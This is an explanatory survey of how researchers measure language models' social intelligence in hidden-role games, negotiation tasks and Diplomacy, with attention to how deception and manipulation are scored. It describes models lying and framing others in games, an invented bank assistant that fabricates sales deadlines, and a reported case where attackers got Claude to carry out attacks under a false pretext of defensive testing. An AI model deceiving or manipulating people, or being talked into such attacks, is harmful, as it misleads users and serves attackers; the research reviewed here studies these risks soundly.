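# Testing the social intelligence of language models in games and stories, and why harmful abilities are measured less

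## What the tests are and what is said to be missing from them

Researchers test the social intelligence of language models by measuring whether a model can work out what someone else knows, wants or intends, and whether it can act on the answer. A language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Some of the tests are questions taken from psychology. Others are based on party games, strategy games, novels and films, and require the model to play a part. *PRISON* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, objected that research of this second kind looks mostly at useful skills, such as reasoning and collaboration, and leaves criminal potential, which includes deception and manipulation, largely unmeasured.

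In Werewolf, a party game, the useful skills and the harmful ones are hard to separate. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a nine-player version. Three players are secretly werewolves, and the other six are on the "good" side. The good side includes a Seer, who inspects one player each night to learn their side, a Witch, who can rescue or poison someone, and a Hunter, who can shoot. The werewolves kill at night, and during the day the survivors make speeches and vote one player out.

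In this invented round, every player is a language model. It is the first morning and one villager is dead. Player 7, the Seer, truthfully announces that it inspected Player 4 overnight and found a werewolf, but nobody else on the good side can check this. Player 4 reasons that a second claim to be the Seer will divide the players. It says that it is the real Seer, that it inspected Player 2 and found Player 2 good, and that Player 7 is a werewolf trying to get rid of the Seer before nightfall. Player 2 really is good, which the werewolves have known from the start. Player 2 also knows its own role, so the one part of the speech it can check is correct, and it votes with Player 4. The two other werewolves and the Hunter do the same, and Player 7 is voted out by five votes to three.

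In one speech, Player 4 reasoned about what the others knew, won over two players, hid its role and shifted its own guilt onto an innocent player. A researcher who records only the winner will end up with a point for one side. Another could correctly describe the speech as good reasoning, effective persuasion or framing an innocent player.

### Questions to answer and scenes to play

The simpler kind of test consists of questions with known answers. In a false-belief story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the question is where Anna will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because Anna did not see the move. Answering correctly requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes, wants or feels. ToMi, a set of questions for models, tests this sort of gap between what different people know. Another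 set, FauxPas, covers embarrassing blunders. Social-IQ, which Amir Zadeh and colleagues published in 2019, is a question-answering benchmark (a standard set of test items) for artificial social intelligence.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticize such tests on two grounds in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. The classic tests are so old that they probably appear in models' training data, and a model could then answer from memory without understanding the characters. Many newer tests cover only social awareness, the ability to follow other people's emotions, beliefs and motives, and omit what the paper calls social facility, the ability to act smoothly in a relationship.

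Their own test, the Situational Evaluation of Social Intelligence (SESI), deals with the first complaint fairly well. They took real situations from people who had asked for help on Reddit and prepared 100 four-option questions for each of five social abilities. They based the correct answers on the consensus of the five most endorsed replies. New questions can be written from new posts. The best of 13 models, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, scored 55.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Those models and their scores are long out of date, but their most common mistake is still of interest. They were "superficially friendly" and recommended tolerance towards someone who had done harm, regardless of how serious the harm was.

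SESI only partly addresses the second complaint, because the model picks the wisest of four replies but doesn't have to use it in a conversation where someone responds.

Lists of questions leave out interaction over many turns. To test it, researchers turn a language model into an agent by giving it a role, a goal and a memory of events, and then let it act among other agents or people. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal of games for this. It uses a scheme that divides social intelligence into understanding the situation, understanding what others intend and believe, and behaving suitably. A game requires all three at once, and its opponents change their play in response to the model. The survey separates games in which players mostly choose and hardly talk, such as the prisoner's dilemma,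 poker and auctions, from games in which talk is itself a move, such as negotiation, Diplomacy and Werewolf.

Using games as tests does not remove the memory problem. Feng and colleagues warn that models' training text may well include the classic games. It probably includes material on Werewolf too. Wu and colleagues at Tencent gathered nearly 1.4 million characters of Werewolf strategy and literature, partly by crawling the web, where other developers can find the same advice. But the training text cannot include the speeches and votes of a new game.

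The other source of long interactions is fiction. Models play characters in a plot that researchers take from a novel, script or film, or write in that style. Wu and colleagues at Fudan call both games and stories realistic simulations, and contrast them with "simplified task settings". They grant that these simulations do not literally reproduce the world, but argue that fiction rooted in real life distils human behaviour and that researchers can rerun it under controlled conditions.

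The more realistic tests are also noisier. A false-belief question has one right answer, whereas weak players can win a game of Werewolf through luck or because their opponents were weaker. The Tencent group ran about 600 games for each of three line-ups of models to get stable win rates, and even then each rate applies only to the line-up that produced it.

### Manipulation, and three ways of measuring it

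In its plain meaning, social intelligence is the ability to understand other minds and use that understanding to reach social goals, good or bad. Xu and colleagues use the term less neutrally. They introduce it as something that lets people reduce conflict and foster cooperation, and they credit those who have a lot of it with avoiding behaviour that makes others feel diminished. Player 4 is very socially intelligent by the neutral definition, but by theirs it is hard to say what Player 4 is good at.

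*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, offers usable definitions for the harmful side. Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts, reasons and evidence, and leaves the person free to examine them and say no. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that examination, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study classes deception, deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. It treats coercion separately because coercion forcibly restricts a person's options.

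Rational persuasion differs from manipulation in its method, not its result. If Player 7 had argued from the voting record, it would have used rational persuasion, even if the table had then voted out the wrong player. Player 4's claim to be the Seer is deception. Player 4 could instead have manipulated Player 2 without saying anything false, by frightening it with the thought of dying that night. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm from outcome harm. They hold that process harm is present whenever someone manipulates, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change is bad for the target.

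Tests also differ in whether they measure capability, propensity or efficacy. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a bank wants to know whether its chat assistant would make up a deadline to sell a poor savings fund. The bank's testers first order the assistant to make one up, and it does so fluently in 48 conversations out of 50. This measures capability, what the assistant can do when it tries. They then tell it only to favour the fund, and it makes up a deadline in one conversation out of 50. This measures propensity, how often it does so without being ordered to. Finally, they compare customers who heard the false deadline with customers who read a leaflet, and find that equal shares of both groups bought the fund. This measures efficacy, whether the behaviour changes what the other party believes or does, and here it shows no effect. Testers who each saw only one of these results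 could call the same assistant dangerous, nearly honest or ineffective.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which a model pursued a covert goal, either with or without instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting manipulative sentences is therefore not enough to measure how people react, and a high success rate does not show that manipulation caused the changes.

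### The objection and the five studies behind it

Wu and colleagues at Fudan make the objection in one sentence of the related-work section of *PRISON* (June 2025). They write that existing work "predominantly focuses on positive abilities" and give reasoning and collaboration as examples. They present their own test, in which models act out crimes adapted from films, as the remedy.

The claim is narrower than it may sound. A paragraph earlier, the same paper cites many studies of persuasion, manipulation and deception in language models. It criticizes that work for mostly using simplified, isolated tasks, and finds a lack of tests that measure harmful ability in a rich social setting over several turns. Because the claim is qualified by "predominantly", a single counterexample would not refute it, but the paper supports it with only five citations and no count of the field, which is not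 enough to establish it.

Two of the five stand for reasoning. One is the Tencent study of Werewolf, an odd choice because a large part of that work was teaching a program to lie well. Wu and colleagues did set out to improve reasoning. They joined a language model, which handles the talk, to a separate program, the Thinker, which decides how to vote and what to claim. The Thinker learned from 18,800 recorded human games and from play against copies of itself. But the tasks they list as demanding slow, analytical reasoning include hiding one's identity and communication "involving deception and disguise". They also found werewolf speech so much harder to optimise than honest speech that they gave the werewolf side five training iterations for every one on the good side.

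The other, *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is a test built on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which each player leads a civilisation. The game is mixed-motive, meaning that players can gain by cooperating but also by making others lose. They can trade technologies, negotiate ceasefires, form alliances, bribe one another's units and go to war. The measures Qi and colleagues name are population, cities, technologies, units, explored land and a total score. If a player signed a ceasefire intending to break it, these measures would reflect the trick only if it affected growth. The models of the time made little progress in the full game anyway.

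One of the three papers cited on collaboration, *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two players work for a shared score. Its agent predicts what its teammate is about to do, plans around that prediction and corrects it when the teammate does something else. This is a practical form of theory of mind. The players never exchange messages, and neither can gain by misleading the other.

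In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) had teams of three or more agents wash dishes or lay out afternoon tea in a simulated home. They measured how many time steps the teams took to finish and how much text the agents exchanged. Appointing a leader cut the time by 9.76% for a team of three GPT-3.5 agents; the gain for three GPT-4 agents was smaller and could be due to chance. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the agents' messages for cooperative behaviours, such as sharing information or asking for guidance. A scheme that labels only cooperative behaviours has no label for misleading teammates.

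The last is a 2024 study by Manuel Mosquera and colleagues of whether language-model agents cooperate in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games. Qi and colleagues class Melting Pot as mixed-motive but without explicit communication between players, so players can exploit each other but can't lie to each other in words.

### Three things the objection could mean

The strongest form of the objection is that harmful behaviour does not occur in these tests. This is nearly true of the kitchen and household tests, because their designers gave every player the same goal and so removed the motive. Guo and colleagues did allow for ambition by letting agents elect their leader, but they report that the agents were generally not power-seeking and often voted for somebody else. The claim is plainly false for Werewolf, since a werewolf cannot play without deceiving. Feng and colleagues add two cases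 from their survey. In 2023, Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues saw Werewolf agents use camouflage and confrontation that nobody had programmed in, although a game with hidden roles rewards camouflage whether or not anyone mentions it. In a set of negotiation games, agents earned more when they pretended to be desperate or insulted the other side.

A weaker claim is that the behaviour occurs but gets no score of its own. The Werewolf study supports this claim in more detail than the objectors mention. Besides win rates, Wu and colleagues at Tencent report a "Behavior Score" from Werewolf competitions, which gives weight to decisions such as whom the Witch poisons and whom the Hunter shoots. Werewolves score 0.00 under every model, so the score does not distinguish good liars from bad ones. The win rate does reflect how well the werewolves lie, but it also depends on how everyone else plays. The highest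 werewolf win rate came in a line-up where one version of GPT-4, playing on the good side, voted too cautiously.

The same study contains something close to a deception score, though the researchers present it as a measure of speech quality. Ten people who knew the game well ranked about 2,000 speeches without knowing which model had produced them. The gaps between models were widest for werewolves, chiefly because weaker models revealed their role, so the werewolf rankings measure concealment. Akbulut and colleagues also point to MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark that explicitly evaluates deception, manipulation and power-seeking. The claim about scoring therefore holds for the five cited studies better than for the whole field.

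Even a good deception score may not answer the objection, because counting every lie in a game gives evidence only about play. A player cast as a werewolf is told to lie, and everyone at the table expects lies, so a successful bluff shows that a model can deceive but is little evidence of its propensity to do so. It shows that the deception works on whoever is listening, and in most of these tests the listeners are other models. Akbulut and colleagues make this criticism of benchmarks in general. They argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, and that a simulated user is only as informative as the simulation is faithful.

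The Werewolf study has a little evidence that models deceive people less easily than they deceive other models. In 200 games that seated one human with eight models, GPT-4 with the Thinker won 65.0% of its games as a werewolf, compared with 78.4% and 79.9% in two line-ups of models only. Wu and colleagues at Tencent conclude that human players often suspect werewolves that might fool other models, for instance because the wolves vote as a block. They may be right, but the games with people also left out the over-cautious version of GPT-4 that had made it easier for werewolves to win, and eight of the nine players were still models.

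If the objection means this, it also applies to *PRISON*. Its crimes come from films, models play the criminals, and the two main measures cover what those models say and how much of it other models recognise. Neither measures whether a person came to believe something false. Studies with human participants get closer, but no study design can close the gap completely, because researchers cannot defensibly inflict real harm on the people they recruit. As a stand-in for harm, Akbulut and colleagues checked whether participants would commit money after talking to the model.

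## Choosing a hidden-role game to test persuasion and deduction

In a hidden-role game, a few players share a secret and everyone else tries to work out who they are. Examples include Werewolf (also known as Mafia), Avalon and Among Us. To turn one into a test, researchers replace the human moderator with a program that deals the roles, sends each model only the messages its player may see, and counts the votes. Because the program stores every role, it can immediately check one player's guess about another, which is rarely possible in ordinary conversation.

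The log usually contains the public speeches, the private messages (such as those werewolves use to choose their victim), the night actions, the votes and the order in which players left the game. Some researchers also save the private reasoning a model writes before it speaks.

The games differ in how much evidence players get besides what others say. On the first morning of Werewolf, players may know little beyond who was killed. Avalon provides more evidence through its votes and quests. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three Good players and two Evil players, who know each other's roles. A leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes on the team, and its members secretly play pass or fail cards. A single fail card sinks the quest, and the first side to win three quests wins the game. If a team of two fails, at least one member is Evil, whatever the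 two say afterwards. In Among Us, originally a video game, crewmates complete tasks on a map while impostors sabotage the work and kill crewmates, so much of the evidence is about where players went.

Werewolf is probably the best choice for a researcher interested mainly in persuasion. Avalon is better for deduction, because a player who distrusts every speech can still reason from the quest results. Among Us also requires players to find their way around, which can affect the results more than anything else.

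### Three skills in one vote

In the nine-player round described earlier, Player 4, a werewolf, persuaded the group to vote out Player 7, the real Seer. Eight players were alive, five of them good. If everyone who did not vote for Player 7 voted for Player 4, then three of the five good players, or 60%, voted for a werewolf. This share is the usual measure of deduction. Random votes would have scored 43%, because each good player could vote for seven others, three of them werewolves. The good side did better than chance and still lost its Seer, because the werewolves all voted the same way. Player 7 had already inspected Player 4, so had nothing to deduce. Without Player 7's vote, the share is two out of four, or 50%.

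If *n* players are alive and *w* of them are wolves, a villager who votes at random for another player picks a wolf with probability *w*/(*n* − 1). This chance rate is 2/5, or 40%, with two wolves among six players, and it changes as players die.

| Game and stage | Players alive | Hidden opponents | Chance of a correct random vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf, before any death | 6 | 2 | 40% |
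| The same game, after the wolves kill a villager | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| Nine-player Werewolf, after the first death | 8 | 3 | 43% |
| Five-player Avalon, throughout | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| Among Us with five crewmates and two impostors, at the start | 7 | 2 | 33% |

A detection rate can't be interpreted without knowing the rate expected from random guessing. For example, a villager who finds a wolf 45% of the time does slightly better than random guessing before the first death and slightly worse after it.

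Persuasion is harder to judge from the log. Player 2 and the Hunter voted with Player 4, but the speech may not have changed either vote. The Hunter, for example, may have distrusted Player 7 all along. To credit the speech, a researcher needs to know how each listener planned to vote just before and just after it.

A simpler measure of manipulation is how often the daily vote removes a villager, but it also has a chance rate. With five players left, two of them wolves, picking a player at random would remove a villager 60% of the time, so a wolf team with a "manipulation rate" of 60% may have achieved nothing. The matching measure of resistance to manipulation is how often the good side eliminates its own Seer or Witch. That can happen because a wolf framed the Seer well, or because the Seer played badly and looked guilty without being framed.

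Researchers measure concealment by how long a member of the minority survives and how often the minority wins. Both measures depend heavily on the other players. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Survival* that a werewolf can hide by echoing the good side while contributing little, and that a player can make poor decisions and still win with strong teammates.

### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

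Much of the early work scored models by win rate or survival. Song and colleagues place AvalonBench, a 2023 test by Jonathan Light and colleagues, in this group. Such scores don't measure skill at lying separately from the outcome of the game. Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues did examine deception, along with trust and confrontation, in their 2023 Werewolf study, but Song and colleagues class that assessment as human judgement and object that it is subjective. In 2024, Yizhou Chi and colleagues published AmongAgents, a text version of Among Us.

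A more systematic attempt came from Liu, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *INTERINTENT*, who scored individual moves in five-player Avalon. Before speaking, each model chose two or three intentions from a fixed list covering interrogation, defence, confrontation, concealment, deception, persuasion and teamwork. It then planned a statement, considered how the others would take it, revised it if necessary and spoke. Liu and colleagues ran 40 games with GPT-3.5 and five with GPT-4, and set four tasks:

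- **Selecting an intention.** Annotators rejected a choice if it contradicted the facts of the game, the player's role or the player's other intentions, as when an evil player forgot which side it was on. GPT-3.5 chose reasonably 87.5% of the time and GPT-4 88.8%.
- **Following it.** Annotators rated how well the model's thinking and speech carried out the intention, without errors. They rated 47.5% of GPT-3.5's responses and 64.8% of GPT-4's as good.
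- **Summarising it.** The model had to identify its own intentions afterwards from its thoughts and speech. GPT-4 scored 83.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones, and beat the human participants.
- **Guessing the intentions of others.** The model saw only what the other players had said. Here the models trailed humans by 20%.

The 88% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a "reasonable" intention only has to avoid contradictions. Liu and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether it was the best one available. The human comparison for the last two tasks comes from three master's students, and the models are several generations old. Still, the contrast between the first task and the last makes sense, because following the state of a game is easier than working out what someone intends.

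Liu and colleagues name deception in their study but do not score it separately. Their selection score is a share of all intentions, so a sensible lie counts the same as a sensible question. Their results also give a reason to distrust win rates. They report that better handling of intentions is associated with winning, yet on their measure the loyal players outperformed the evil ones even in games the loyal side lost.

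### How a win rate hides the liar

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. In this grid world modelled on Among Us, one model controlled five crewmates and another controlled two impostors. The impostors won about 92.7% of the time, but this is a poor measure of deception. Crewmates also lose if they fail to finish their tasks in time, so an impostor could win without fooling anybody. Shindo and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to poor navigation, even though a route-planning program advised the players at every step. They add that the game's settings may favour impostors.

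The players also never talk. Shindo and colleagues left out discussion so that players could not make up for poor observation with good rhetoric, and each player votes on what it has seen. The game therefore tests deduction from behaviour. It does not measure persuasion, and it measures deception only as part of the win rate.

The game is informative as a test of deduction. Crewmates voted for an impostor 29.9% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance, and larger models did not do reliably better. All six models were openly available and had 14 to 120 billion parameters, so the result doesn't cover the strongest systems. The 33% baseline is exact only at the start, because a random vote succeeds 40% of the time once one crewmate has died and both impostors remain. In Shindo and colleagues' breakdown of 64,184 votes, those based on weak cues, such as a player moving erratically,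 found an impostor 43.9% of the time. That looks like some skill if the baseline is 33%, but hardly any if it is 40%.

Public leaderboards have a milder form of the same problem. In February 2026 Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena, the benchmarking platform it launched with Kaggle. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) explains that models play both villagers and werewolves, which tests their ability to detect manipulation and to deceive. But the leaderboard gives each model a single "equilibrium rating", so a model that deceives well but detects manipulation poorly could get the same rating as one with the opposite strengths.

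Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in its evaluation on 22 January 2026. Kelly credits them with noticing when players' votes contradict their claims, which is a villager's skill. Publishing separate ratings for villagers and werewolves would take little work, since the platform must already record which role each model played. A werewolf rating would still mix lying with other skills, such as choosing whom to kill, but it would measure deception much more closely than the combined rating does.

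Any ranking from a single game is also limited. *MindGames* (2026) argues that single-game tests cannot capture the range of reasoning that real settings demand, so it combines several games in an arena that grew out of a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference.

### Comparing models with a skilled human player

Song and colleagues measure whether a model would make the same move as a good human player, rather than how often it wins. They transcribed more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, and marked decisive moments involving the most valuable player. For each question, the model sees the public information available at that moment and picks one of nine answers. The correct answer is what the player did, and the others are plausible moves that should turn out worse.

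The questions cover role inference, strategic judgement, deception, persuasive statements and the weighing of alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 72.0%, and GPT-5 scored 60.3%. Both did better on persuasive statements (87.7% and 79.5%) than on deception (69.5% and 52.5%). The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 31.7%, well above the 11% expected from guessing among nine answers, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random.

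A more serious worry is that Song and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce the test material, including the wrong answers, and the same model then beat the runner-up by more than ten points. It may be the best player of the group, but it may also find its own wrong answers easier to spot. Treating one player's move as the only correct answer is also questionable, since another expert might have won with a different bluff.

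Deception has its own score here, but the score is ambiguous. It covers both detecting other people's lies and maintaining a disguise, so a player who is good at catching liars as a villager but would be bad at lying as a wolf could still do well. Recognising a good bluff in a list is also much easier than inventing one and sticking to it while seven other players ask questions.

Song and colleagues also tested susceptibility to rhetoric by rewriting all the speeches as objective summaries while leaving the public evidence unchanged. Scores on voting and identifying opponents rose by 6.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, relative to their original scores. GPT-5 gained only 1.3%, and GPT-5-nano lost 4.1%. Some models seem to have been treating a speaker's urgings as instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, however, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse with the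 summaries.

### Watching a speech change minds

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) measures what listeners think before and after a speech in a seven-player game of Mafia. After each public message, a program copies every living player's conversation and asks the copy questions, such as how it would rank the other players from most to least suspicious. The questions and answers never enter the conversation that the player uses to continue the game. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

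In one of their recorded games, six players are alive. Three of them suspect Alex most, two suspect Gray and one suspects Casey. Logan, who is secretly Mafia, then criticises Gray's interpretation of the first night. Now four players suspect Gray most and two suspect Logan. Karpov and colleagues measure the shift by adding up the changes in each suspect's share of the players and halving the total:

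½ × (3/6 for Alex + 2/6 for Gray + 1/6 for Casey + 2/6 for Logan) = 4/6

Two thirds of the players have changed their top suspect in one step. Finley, who is also Mafia, joins in. Five players now suspect Gray, and the group votes Gray out five to one.

One of those five votes came from Bailey, who had moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects. But when asked directly about roles, Bailey still called Gray a villager, and its confidence had dropped only from 80 to 75. These private answers suggest that the Mafia got the vote without changing Bailey's belief that Gray was a villager. A researcher who saw only the votes would probably conclude that the Mafia had deceived Bailey about Gray's role. Gray's own vote was also odd, because it voted for Bailey shortly after privately labelling Bailey as a villager and Logan as Mafia.

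Such mismatches were uncommon. In a batch of 30 games, 86.3% of votes went to the player the voter had just named as its top suspect, compared with 23.5% for random voting. Votes are therefore a fair guide to stated suspicion, at least for the DeepSeek model that played these games in Russian.

The private answers are unstable, however. Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine frozen moments, and 46.7% of the pairs of answers disagreed. The disagreements were concentrated in introductions and night actions. A changed answer after a speech may partly reflect this instability. The count of suspicions also includes the Mafia's own answers, which may be strategic.

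Replaying the game many times from just before the speech, sometimes with the speech and sometimes with a neutral remark, would measure influence more reliably. Karpov and colleagues have the tools for this. They replayed 11 decisions, each with the original statement and 19 alternatives, but they continued each version only once, and a new statement could come with a change in the speaker's vote. For now, their method is better for finding moments of persuasion than for scoring them, and it has no separate score for deception.

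### Which statements are lies?

In Werewolf, a player's role doesn't show whether a given statement is a lie, because a werewolf may tell the truth all day and a villager may be honestly mistaken. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed their study of Chinese Werewolf, *Tells of a Lying Machine*, around this difficulty. They analysed 150 games by 12 models and compared 1,394 speeches by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out special roles because the role itself changes how a player talks. A Seer, for example, has inspections to report.

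The wolves used more words expressing certainty and also more words expressing uncertainty. By one measure, the clearest difference was that they used more emotional language, but almost all of that difference came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Removing that word from the dictionary nearly eliminated the difference, so the original word count was not good evidence that models get emotional when they lie.

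Three people who did not know the speakers' roles rated 392 speeches and agreed closely with one another, which weakens the objection that such judgements are too subjective to use. They found the wolves more emotional, more inclined to over-explain their defence, keener to appear trustworthy and more focused on themselves. Five model judges identified a speaker's side from a single speech with 60.8% to 70.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

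None of this isolates lying, because wolves also know who their teammates are and want a different outcome from the other players, and either fact could change how they talk. Despite its title, the study does not score deception. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true, and they say their findings concern "role-associated language rather than verified lying".

A program could automatically count false claims about roles and inspections by checking them against the game's data. It would catch Player 4's false claims that it was the Seer and had inspected Player 2, but it would miss the subtler suggestion that Player 7 wanted the Seer dead before nightfall, because that is a claim about a motive. Saad and colleagues credit WOLF, a 2025 Werewolf study by Mrinal Agarwal and colleagues, with labelling deception statement by statement. In the same year, Satvik Golechha and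 Adrià Garriga-Alonso published an Among Us sandbox with the stated purpose of measuring and detecting deception. The claim that nobody studies deception separately is therefore out of date for hidden-role games.

Saad and colleagues get their own labels by choosing each tactic before a model writes the line. Their list of 37 tactics includes sharing evidence, half-truths, reversed accusations and gaslighting. A program sets the roles and quest results of an Avalon game, and models write lines to fit the assigned tactics. One Good player, the Investigator, has to name the two Evil players. A random guess at the pair would be right one time in six.

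The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on this material and tested it on 25 games it had not seen. Their best version did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. This is useful evidence about frontier models of 2026, but the comparison favours the small model because its training games were produced in the same way as the test games, so it had practised on this style of lying. In 20 games played by people, every trained version improved on the untrained Qwen3-8B, which suggests that at least some of the skill carries over. *AVCORP* scores the ability to catch a liar. The researchers assigned the lies, so the results do not show how well any of these models would deceive if it chose its own moves.

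### Lying that the rules allow

The objection that lies told in a game are little evidence of a model's propensity to lie applies to every lie described so far, because the rules allowed each one and the player's role usually demanded it. Cui and colleagues concede this when they call wolf speech role-prescribed. They also had six models speak at the same point in the same games, once as a villager and once as a wolf told to sound like a villager. Switching the role in the prompt from villager to wolf was enough to make the models sound more certain. Their behaviour depended on the instruction, as it did for the bank's assistant that made up deadlines when ordered to.

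A model that plays a werewolf badly isn't necessarily honest either. It may just be bad at the game, and more games of the same kind won't show which is true. A better test would keep the secret, the incentives and the vote, but would not present the task as a game or tell the model to deceive. For example, the players could be described as a committee looking for the source of a leak. If the model playing the guilty member then lied, it would have chosen to do so, although it might still have recognised the set-up as a test.

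The objection is weaker against claims about capability. Kelly argues that Werewolf is useful for safety research because it lets researchers probe a model's capacity to deceive without real-world stakes. An instruction to lie helps with that. A model that keeps a false story consistent through several days of questioning has shown that it can, even if it was told to lie.

The game's permission to lie mostly doesn't matter when testing whether models can detect lies. A villager that votes out the Seer has made a real mistake, and models make similar mistakes outside games. Saad and colleagues cite a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing, and Claude carried out their attacks. But models probably detect lies better in Werewolf than they would outside it, because a villager knows from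 the rules that another player is lying, a warning Claude didn't have.

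## Choosing a negotiation or group task to test collaboration

To test collaboration, researchers need a task in which players gain by working together. In the game Werewolf, a werewolf and a villager have no reason to help each other because they can't both win. A mixed-motive game, in which players' interests partly align and partly conflict, tests collaboration but also gives a model the chance to exploit its partners.

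The public goods game is a simple example. Four players hold 10 tokens each, and each chooses privately how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 40 grows to 64 and each player ends with 16. If only Player A withholds its tokens, the pot of 30 grows to 48 and each player receives 12. Player A also keeps its original 10, so it ends with 22 while the others have 12. The group's total falls from 64 to 58.

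Each token in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who put it in. In a single round, a player therefore earns more by withholding tokens, whatever the others do. Ranking players by their earnings would put the exploiter first, while scoring the group's total would penalise the exploitation.

Over several rounds, the result also depends on how the others react. The table shows three rounds of the same game.

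| What happens | Player A | Each of the others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always contributes | 48 | 48 | 192 |
| A always withholds, and the others keep contributing | 66 | 36 | 174 |
| A always withholds, and the others stop after round one | 42 | 32 | 138 |

In the last case, Player A still beats everyone at its table, but it would have earned 6 more tokens by contributing. A ranking that compares players only with those they played against would not show this mistake.

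### Team tasks, shared resources and bargaining

Guo and colleagues scored their household teams on speed and on how much text they exchanged, and gave the agents no reason to exploit one another. Agents in Melting Pot, the suite that Mosquera and colleagues used, do have a reason to exploit one another, but they can't send messages, so a cooperation score there doesn't measure how they handle promises or lies.

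Tests with shared resources often let agents exchange messages. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, several agents draw on a common resource over many turns and can discuss how much each should take. Feng and colleagues report that successful communication was critical for cooperation in GovSim, and that negotiation made up 62% of the dialogue.

Bargaining tests usually have a simpler score, such as the price a buyer and a seller agree on. The score can depend heavily on which role the model plays. Feng and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xia and colleagues in which playing the buyer was harder for models, and larger models made better sellers but not better buyers. The price also doesn't show how a player got it, since a seller who describes a product truthfully and one who invents a rival offer could both sell it for 80.

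Some negotiation tasks deliberately include exploitation. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave agents different incentives, which could make an agent greedy or lead it to attack the others. According to Feng and colleagues, the other agents could detect such intruders. Among broader tests of social behaviour, SOTOPIA includes bargaining and SocialGym includes economic games.

### CICERO and the dispute over its honesty

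Diplomacy combines bargaining with betrayal. Seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for regions called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate, then submit their moves. Players need allies to get ahead, but each is trying to win alone, so alliances tend to collapse.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, introduced CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy and talks with other players in ordinary English. CICERO combined a language model with a planning system. It inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations, and wrote messages to further its own plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

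These results measure success at the game, which depends on tactics as well as communication. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games in which seven copies of CICERO played one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either CICERO's normal ones, versions reduced to game moves, or random messages from old games.

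CICERO did best with the stripped-down messages, but it gained only 0.2 more supply centres with them than with random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres. Its messages apparently mattered little to how well it did, at least against copies of itself.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran two dozen games with people, and compared what players planned, said and did. Players entered their intended moves before negotiating and their final moves afterwards. If England suggested that Germany move to Sweden, and Germany changed its original plan and moved there, England had persuaded Germany. If Germany agreed to move to Sweden but attacked England in Norway, Germany had broken a commitment. The human players also labelled messages as truthful or deceptive.

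CICERO won nearly every game, including against top players. But it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a machine. This contradicts much of what others had written about CICERO. The Washington Post, for example, called it "adept at negotiation and trickery".

Whether CICERO deceived its allies depends partly on what counts as deception. Suppose Germany sincerely agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception because England is left with a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues would count it only if Germany misled England deliberately. The difference matters because CICERO generated messages from planned moves, so a promise could match the plan when CICERO sent it and become false when the plan changed.

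CICERO could also still have misled an ally, even though it deceived less often than the human players did. The retest is better evidence against the claim that it won because of trickery.

### Comparing actions, reasons and messages

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to 24 mixed-motive games. The games fall into four levels: single encounters between two players, repeated encounters, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information. They include the public goods game, a shared-resource game, bargaining, an auction and Werewolf. Most can be played with or without messages.

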